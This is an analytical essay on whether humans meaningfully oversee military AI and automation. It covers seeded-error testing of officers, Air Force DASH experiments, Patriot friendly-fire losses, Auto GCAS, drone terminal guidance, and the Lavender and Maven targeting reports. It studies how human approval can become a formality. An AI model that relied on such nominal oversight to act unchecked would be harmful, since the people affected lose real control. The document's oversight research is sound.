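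The last remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this and cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI for planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. No comparison group saw the robot's opinion first, so committing may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. On the ship, a forced 15-second pause before each decision would also take as long as a full check.

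### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose a navy's officers approved 98 percent of a machine's recommendations. The machine may be very reliable, or the officers may have stopped judging its recommendations. The table shows two invented officers who each review 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. One checks carefully, while the other rejects one in 50 at random.

| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
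|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 15 | 0.4 on average |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 5 | 19.6 on average |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 5 | 19.6 on average |

An officer who checks the machine's recommendations and one who approves them without checking can have identical approval rates. Even a rate of 100 percent would be correct if the machine had made no mistakes. Logging how long each officer took would help a little, since nobody can do a 15-second check in two seconds, but an officer can also look at the screen for 15 seconds without checking anything.

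Military testing doesn't routinely determine whether people can take authority back in time and use it well. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warned that an operator's presence alone doesn't establish human oversight. They did not assess whether people can supervise agentic AI systems, because that requires experiments with human subjects.

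Testers can tell the two officers apart by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong, called seeded errors, and counting how many each officer stops. If an officer misses all ten seeded errors, their true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 26 percent, because an officer with that rate would miss all ten only about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). If the pass mark is six out of ten, an officer who catches 80 percent of errors will pass about 97 percent of the time, and one who catches 20 percent will pass less than 1 percent of the time. Testers must also count how many correct recommendations each officer rejects, because an officer who rejects everything would stop every seeded error.

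Holbrook's experiments and the West Point study were in effect tests of this kind. But both contained far more bad advice than a fielded system should produce, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

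Seeded errors should therefore be about as rare as real ones. If 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, an officer has to review about 1,000 to see ten errors, which takes just over four hours at 15 seconds each. A navy could spread this over several watches in a simulator. The errors also need to come after a long run of good advice. *The Development of Overtrust*, a civilian study, used a hypothetical robot that failed to feed a cat after a series of successful feedings. The failure showed which participants had stopped checking on the cat.

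Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as a missile the machine never flags, because an officer who catches every false alarm may still miss a threat the machine missed. The West Point experiment couldn't measure whether people catch omissions, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Airports already test screeners during real work, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A navy could insert deliberately wrong recommendations into real operations only if something reliably stopped them before they reached a launcher. In a simulator, an officer who approves a wrong recommendation shoots down only a simulated airliner, and the testers learn how well the officer's approval works as a safeguard.

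## What have command and control experiments measured?

Researchers have run command and control experiments for about two decades, first on teams of people and more recently on crews using AI planning tools. These experiments are a natural place to insert wrong recommendations or change who decides partway through. At least one experiment on people measured how changing the division of authority affects a team. The published results on AI tools cover the tools' speed and the quality of their plans, but not the effects of transferring authority.

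### Dividing authority among people

NATO research groups developed an influential model that describes command arrangements along three dimensions: how the organisation allocates decision rights, who interacts with whom, and how widely information spreads. In a traditional hierarchy, the commander holds most of the decision rights, and information follows the chain of command. At the opposite extreme, "edge" C2, people throughout the force share information freely and make many decisions themselves.

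One of the groups, SAS-065, turned this into a maturity model. A force at the higher levels can use several arrangements and has to notice when the current one no longer suits the situation and switch to another. This is close to authority transfer, but only between people. In a 2017 review of this work, Alberts reports that real forces had changed their arrangement between phases of a single mission.

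A later group, SAS-085, found that having two well-chosen arrangements to choose from was almost as good as having three or more. If the same holds for machines, testing would be much easier, because a system with fewer modes has far fewer switches between modes to test.

Alberts also reports, from case studies and anecdotes, that commanders and staff usually believed their chosen arrangement was working as intended when they had drifted into a different one. A captain could similarly believe that officers were checking every track long after they had begun to approve the machine's choices by habit.

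### A terrorist plot in 68 pieces

Researchers tested these arrangements with ELICIT, a computer game in which a team works out the details of a fictional terrorist attack. In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students, all with military or government experience. Each session had 17 roles and 68 clues. Each player received two clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, so nobody could solve the puzzle alone. Players couldn't talk, but they could send clues to each other or post them on shared screens. Each player then submitted an answer on who would attack what, where and when.

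In the hierarchy, one leader oversaw four team leaders, each with three analysts. Each team handled one of the four questions and could use only the screen for that question. The edge arrangement had no leaders, and everyone could use every screen.

Players in the edge arrangement answered about nine minutes sooner on average than players in the hierarchy. Their accuracy score of 0.69 out of 1 was not significantly different from the hierarchy's 0.66.

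The edge arrangement was faster only when players could also exchange "postcards" with their best guesses so far, which two of the four groups could do. Without postcards, the hierarchy was about as fast. Leweling and Nissen suggest that edge teams absorb the extra work of comparing guesses more easily. That may be right, but in the groups without postcards, the edge players were mostly doctoral students, while the hierarchy players mostly had backgrounds in special operations or intelligence.

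The two groups that changed arrangement after their second session provide the most useful result for authority transfer. The group that moved from edge to hierarchy took about 22.5 minutes longer in its next session, and then recovered. The group that moved the other way became about 14 minutes faster. The two groups that never changed arrangement showed no significant change in speed. Switching a team to a hierarchy therefore seems to slow it down, at least at first, and something similar might happen in a navy when a captain takes decisions back from subordinates.

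But only one group switched in each direction, and both switched between sessions about a week apart, not during a task. The game also changed decision rights less than its labels suggest, and the hierarchy mostly restricted who could see what. Every player submitted an answer in both arrangements, and the main results average all of those answers instead of counting only the leader's.

Later work replaced the human players with software. Manso (2012), in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT*, writes that earlier ELICIT tests with people had broadly matched the NATO model's predictions, but that people's unpredictable behaviour made it hard to hold a team at a chosen point in the model's space. Software players solve that problem, but unpredictable behaviour is part of what a study of authority transfer needs to measure.

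None of this involved handing a decision to a machine. Alberts had noted that such delegation was poorly understood, and he proposed extending the NATO model to robots and software agents. The extended model would describe each one by which decisions it may make and whether someone can override it. A commander could use the override to change its autonomy during an operation. Alberts noted that people had generally thought of software built into networks as having no such override. He called for a campaign of linked experiments on these questions.

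### DASH 2: ten plans in eight seconds

The U.S. Air Force has since run a series of linked experiments with a different aim, to help it decide what software to buy. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) give software teams about two weeks to build and improve a tool for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Staff then try the tool in simulated battles.

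DASH 2, held in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the AI tools gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons for the ranking.

Officials have described the gain in speed very differently. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts this to a 400-fold difference per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Neither account explains the gap between 16 and 400. Producing more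 plans in the same time also raises the per-plan rate, whether or not anyone needs the extra plans.

Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, and concluded that a human would still have to check the plans. Henley's article for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, because people make invalid plans too. But an officer has to know the subject well to notice that a plan uses the wrong sensor.

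### Seventeen hours of checking

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them all. In one hour, that person could review 360, or about 6 percent. Ten seconds is probably also too short to spot the wrong sensor.

The tools rank the 6,000 solutions because there are too many for an officer to read. An officer who reads only the top three for each problem sees 60 solutions, which takes ten minutes at ten seconds each. The officer still makes the final choice, but the software has already ruled out 99 percent of the options. This isn't necessarily a loss of control, since a human staff also discards most ideas before a commander sees them. But the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of solutions.

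It also matters whether the officer can tell valid options from invalid ones. Suppose each of the top three options has an independent 70 percent chance of being valid. At least one will be valid about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³), so an officer who can recognise invalid options will nearly always have a valid one to use. An officer who always takes the first option will choose an invalid one 30 percent of the time. In practice, the three options would probably share some errors, so all three would be invalid more often than this calculation assumes.

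### DASH 3: the best machine against typical people

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. Operators from the U.S., Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's. The machines took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

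This comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance. Picking the best of several tools after the test inflates its score somewhat, because the top scorer probably benefited from luck. If seven tools all had a true validity of 80 percent and each produced 30 plans, the best one would score about 89 percent on average. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. But Henley doesn't report the average machine's score, the best human crew's score, or how many plans either percentage is based on.

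The conditions probably contributed more. Ohlund described them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for the data they knew and absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents.

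The machines received the same documents, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This preparation was legitimate, and a real headquarters could do it too if it had time, but the 97 percent figure reflects the programmers' work preparing the data as well as the tool. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

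The simulation also largely left out weather. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude had given weather as an example of what the DASH 2 tools got wrong, so the DASH 3 score is weak evidence that developers had fixed the problem.

Even a fair comparison of machines and people working separately wouldn't show how well they work together. Suppose a machine produces 100 plans, of which 97 are valid, and an officer reviewing them rejects all three bad ones but also about five good ones. The review is worthwhile if a bad plan could lead to the loss of an aircraft and rejecting a good one causes a minute's delay, but it may not be when missiles are already on their way.

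Henley writes that operators' trust rose steadily during the experiment. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her description suggests she was judging the plans and expected to improve them. More trust is an improvement only if it matches the quality of the plans, but the published account doesn't compare the two.

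### Linked tools and changing rules in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. MASH joined three tools in sequence. The first recommended possible actions for a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to the action, and the third built a full plan around them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation combined tools from different companies.

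If three linked tools are each right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 91 percent of the time (0.97³). At 70 percent each, that falls to about 34 percent. An officer who sees only the finished plan has to catch mistakes from all three stages, including any mistake the first tool made about what the target was.

The published evidence on MASH is mostly testimony. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six. By then the team also had a week's practice, and the developers had been changing the tools in response to operators' comments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way.

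Ohlund also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general who does. Faster planning may therefore save less time than it appears to. If planning falls from 19 minutes to one but the general still takes 15 minutes to approve the plan, the total falls from 34 minutes to 16. Planning is then 19 times as fast, but the whole process is only about twice as fast, and the general's approval is the obvious next step to shorten or delegate.

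Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and showed the results to crews and developers immediately. The scenario changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. Such a change is a realistic trigger for authority transfer, because a strike that a battle manager could approve a minute earlier may now need a general's approval. Henley doesn't report how long the crews took to adjust or whether the tools kept recommending strikes that the new rules forbade.

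### Looking for a transfer

The table shows what the Air Force and its officials have made public about the four events.

| Event | Speed and number of plans | Validity | Workload and trust | Delegation, refusal or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Under 10 seconds per recommendation; 30 times as many options | Similar to people's; 70% in one case | Workload data collected, but no scores reported | No results reported |
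| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% for the best machine, 48% for people | Comments from operators about trust | No results reported |
| MASH, May 2026 | One team's output rose from one task to five or six | Quality reportedly rose; no figures | Comments from operators | No results reported |
| DASH, July 2026 | Process measures collected, but no figures reported | No figures reported | Officials say tools can free operators' attention; no scores reported | No results reported |

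According to officials, the software in these events made proposals and people made the final decisions. This fixed allocation is reasonable for tools that programmers wrote in two weeks, but it means the experiments had no formal delegation of the final decision to measure.

Battle managers did refuse options in a sense, since they chose some from a list and passed over others. Researchers would need to match each choice to the evaluators' verdict on whether the option was valid before using these refusals as evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory may already have some of the necessary data, since Henley writes that its human-performance wing recorded "teaming dynamics" in DASH 2.

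The baseline runs, in which people did the work without the tools, come closest to a takeover. But those crews never had to catch up partway through, so comparing separate runs can't show how long a crew would need to do so after losing a tool 20 minutes into a battle.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon is moving similar tools towards real commands. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir and Lumbra as contributors.

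Agent Network's agents decide which of thousands of reports deserve a commander's attention. The Department of War says the system doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If the system works as planned, that is true of the final choice, because commanders can reject bad options on the screen. But they can't reverse the agents' decision to leave something out if they don't know about it.

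The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. That wording allows some testing to take place after commanders start using the system. This could be valuable because real users behave differently from volunteers in a two-week experiment. In the announcement, the department doesn't say what testers will measure or what result would delay fielding. Useful measures would include how often the agents omit something important, how often commanders reject faulty options, and how well a staff copes when the agents stop working.

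Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official who said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official, who was not directly involved in Agent Network, also described enthusiasm across the department for letting people build their own agents.

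## What does the record of accidents, safety systems and recent wars show?

Machines have shared decisions with military crews for decades, in combat and in routine flying, and some of the record is public. Unlike the Air Force's planning experiments, this record involves real crews with lives at stake, but it contains far fewer usable numbers. The best evidence comes from software that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground. The evidence from wars is thinner, and in some cases the two sides dispute even basic facts.

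### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode was poorly suited to Patriot, which covers lower and busier airspace where it is much easier to misidentify an object. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step.

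Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the airmen. The battery then fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

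By this account the Patriot crew launched the missile, so the decision was formally human. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They estimated that the crew had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Nobody can judge whether the crew had time to make an informed decision not to fire without knowing which figure is right, or whether the two were measured from different moments.

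The battery was also short of communications equipment and could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so it couldn't see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning operation without the headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that advised running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". If the Army used the word as the British did, avoiding such units meant keeping batteries connected to their headquarters, which is a different remedy from taking them out of automatic mode.

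### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, where they could not fire. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

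The director had delegated the decision to fire without realizing it. He either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The safeguard contributed, because it made one command both prepare a launcher and release it to shoot. In the Air Force's drone experiments, operators who misunderstood the automation's settings only lost time or accuracy. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

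The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. An operator who knew that the software classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly could still be badly misled by an alarm.

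The two losses were 18 percent of the 11 engagements by U.S. units, the figure that led an Army general to ask for Hawley's investigation. With so few engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The same two losses were about 0.005 percent of sorties. Neither figure measures how often crews caught the computer's mistakes, because neither includes the tracks that crews rightly left alone.

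It is also unclear whether Patriot should have stayed in manual. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and slower manual firing might have let some of those missiles through. Manual firing might not have saved the Tornado either, since the operators who shot it down pressed the button themselves. The board wanted operators to have more control but warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. The full report is still secret.

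### A crew that supervised in name

According to Hawley, tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, and developers assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley writes that nobody ever tested this assumption. The Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. When tests revealed human errors, officials tended to call them training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

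Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says people claimed to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

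The Army revised the software after the war and ran an operational test of it. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, though he thought the test unit's training was too poor for the results to be fully valid. The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. Ten years later, Hawley acknowledged real improvements, such as teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but wrote that similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script.

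After the F-18 loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. No Patriot fired again during the war, but no more Iraqi missiles came either. A rule that stops batteries from firing prevents friendly fire, but controllers never had to approve a shot against a real missile, and Hawley doubts that they could often have done so in time.

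*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, citing the Patriot losses as one case. Hawley makes a similar complaint about procurement, that testers usually see how crews behave too late to change the design. If they are right, a better switching rule would have solved only part of the problem. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world instead of only those Iraq had, and a descending Tornado fit it.

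### Taking the controls from a pilot about to crash

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control of the aircraft, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

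*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, by NASA's project manager (Skoog, 2009), describes what triggers an automatic recovery. The computer continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the recovery would clear the ground with time to spare. At the last moment, the autopilot flies the recovery without requiring consent, which an unconscious pilot couldn't give. The pilot regains control once the danger has passed. Pilots can also override the system or switch it off.

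*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three aims in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots would switch the system off if it kept taking control of their aircraft for no good reason, and it could not save anyone while it was off.

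To find out when an automatic recovery would interfere with pilots, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop considering an automatic recovery premature and the last moment it could start and still clear the ground.

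Suppose pilots will accept a recovery that starts up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment. If errors in the map, the navigation data and the autopilot could together make the prediction wrong by half a second, the system has to act at least half a second before the last moment. That leaves one second in which a recovery is both safe and acceptable. If the errors could add up to two seconds, no recovery could be both, and the designers would have to choose between recoveries that annoy pilots and recoveries that sometimes start too late to save them. Measuring these errors was one of the flight tests' main objectives.

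Earlier attempts relied less on time and more on height, which is a poor guide because 1,000 feet is plenty in a shallow descent but far too little in a steep dive. Warnings alone had also proved insufficient, since a pilot who has blacked out can't respond to one. Auto GCAS does give a visual cue, two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move together as the automatic recovery approaches. The test pilots liked this, but Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot could use the cue to fly closer to the ground than before, which would undo some of the benefit.

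### Sixteen hundred recoveries

Before the final programme began, an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog's cautious test plan called for engineers to simulate every run first. The first flights would leave the crew at least four seconds to react if the system failed, and later flights would cut this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The reductions would stop earlier if the crew reached their limit. Staff in a control room would watch each dive and could call for an abort.

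Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, more than 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. The crews also flew low to see if the system would pull up needlessly, and on the last flight it never did. If all 1,600 recoveries had worked and were independent of each other, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. They weren't really independent, since the same aircraft flew many similar dives. Still, few switching rules have had a test like this.

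Engineers then made small changes to protect pilots in more situations and to reduce needless recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, while another squadron flew further tests. The F-16 fleet began using the system in late 2014. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed F-16 pilots about how far they trusted the system, in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*.

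### How many pilots has it saved?

Published counts differ slightly. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page has a date. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by April 2022. The total today may well be higher.

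Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* reported that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. Both count a June 2020 flight over Alaska, in which a disoriented pilot rolled past the vertical and dived at about 600 miles per hour before the software took over and levelled the jet about 2,600 feet above the ground. The Safety Center also counts a case from 2021 and one from 2016, in which a pilot descending towards the Gulf of Mexico heard the system's alarm and pulled up without further help. The 2016 case shouldn't count as a transfer of authority, because the pilot kept control throughout. The F-22 also uses a simpler rule than the F-16, with a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so its saves are weak evidence of how well the F-16's terrain prediction works.

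These numbers are small, but each save is unusually convincing because there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would have crashed. A count of saves still leaves out needless recoveries, crashes that the system failed to prevent, and the number of hours flown. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes appears to come from applying the system's design to past accidents, not from its record in service.

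Auto GCAS can also fail when it would be most useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine described an F-16 crash in South Korea in which the pilot lost the navigation system, a reliable view of the horizon and Auto GCAS at the same time. The pilot couldn't tell which way was level, and Auto GCAS couldn't help because it needed the same data.

### Why this rule could pass a test

Auto GCAS is the strongest candidate for a validated military rule on transferring control. It specifies in advance who starts with control, what triggers a transfer, whether the pilot must consent, how the pilot can refuse, and when control returns. The rule also has serious empirical support. Its designers measured what pilots would accept, tested the rule against the danger it was meant to prevent, and then saw it work in service.

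The task made this possible. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not hit the ground, and terrain, unlike an enemy, does not use jamming or deception. Each test gives a clear result within seconds, and engineers can repeat it hundreds of times. An unnecessary recovery is also fairly harmless, because the pilot loses only a few seconds before resuming what they were doing, whereas an air-defence crew that fires unnecessarily may kill 200 people.

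Auto GCAS also waits until a competent pilot would already have acted, so it takes almost no authority away from an alert pilot. A navy could apply the same idea by letting the machine fire at a track only at the last moment when an interceptor could still stop it, which would give the ship's officer as much time as possible to decide. With 12 tracks, though, several of those moments might coincide. The machine would also still have to identify correctly which tracks were missiles, a problem Auto GCAS avoids by using terrain maps.

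The system's success is good evidence for the method but weak evidence about command, because the machine controls the aircraft for a few seconds while the pilot and the commanders still decide where to fly and what to attack.

### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack

Pilots steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine by video from an onboard camera. The video often breaks up near the end of the flight, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped too low for its radio signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the link then fails.

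The pilot has usually chosen the target, so under the U.S. directive such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous. The software takes over the steering when the pilot locks on, and jamming then prevents the pilot from taking it back. A drone 300 metres from its target and flying at 20 metres per second will arrive in 15 seconds. If a civilian walks up to the target during that time, the pilot can't call off the attack.

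In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology incubator, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit with 30–50 percent of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent. Bondar's round ranges look more like practitioners' estimates than counts of logged flights.

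Even the hit rate without terminal guidance is uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in 2025 that 60–80 percent of these drones failed to reach their targets, so only 20–40 percent reached them. Depending on the source, terminal guidance multiplies the hit rate by eight (from 10 to 80 percent) or by only 1.4 (from 50 to 70 percent).

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent. The hit rate for drones with terminal guidance similarly depends on where counting starts. If a unit launched 100 drones, 60 got close enough to lock on and 48 hit, the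 hit rate would be 80 percent from lock-on and 48 percent from launch. Only the rate from launch can fairly be compared with an ordinary drone's rate from launch.

Better-trained units may also get the better drones, or save them for easier targets. Ukraine would be a good place for a fair comparison because units there use many similar drones. A unit could switch the function on or off at random among identical drones on the same stretch of front. Drones using the function could also be compared with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt and which lets the pilot keep control to the end. If the fibre-optic drones hit as often, there is less reason to hand over the steering.

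Even a high hit rate wouldn't measure how often the software drifted to the wrong vehicle, or how often a pilot who had lost the picture would have wanted to stop the attack.

### Gaza: twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man.

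By this account, authority shifted through a general permission given early in the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining why it had picked someone. They formally kept the decision, but the army had removed most of what they needed to make it. No communications link had failed and no single officer had become overloaded when this happened.

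Israel's military rejected this description. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law.

The two accounts differ mostly over what happened before those 20 seconds. A 20-second final approval would be unremarkable if an analyst had already spent an hour on the evidence, but a formality if nobody had. Confirming that a target is a man can show that the system marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked the wrong man. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though the army didn't attack everyone on it.

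Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Six officers who chose to talk to a journalist may not be typical, and the 20-second figure is one person's description of his own work. But the military's reply is largely about what analysts are required to do, and Patriot crews were also required to maintain positive human control. The reported sample check tested how often the machine was right, but the figure needed is how often officers stopped it when it was wrong, and that is missing.

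In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers. This gives some reason to doubt that officers were naturally inclined to defer to the machine. The experiments don't rule out that officers approved targets quickly because their commanders wanted a lot of them.

### Iran: a thousand targets and a school

In the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

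A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force, so the time available for each target depended on how many teams shared the work. If 20 teams had shared it evenly, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The pace shows that the force needed either many reviewers or quick ones, but not which it had.

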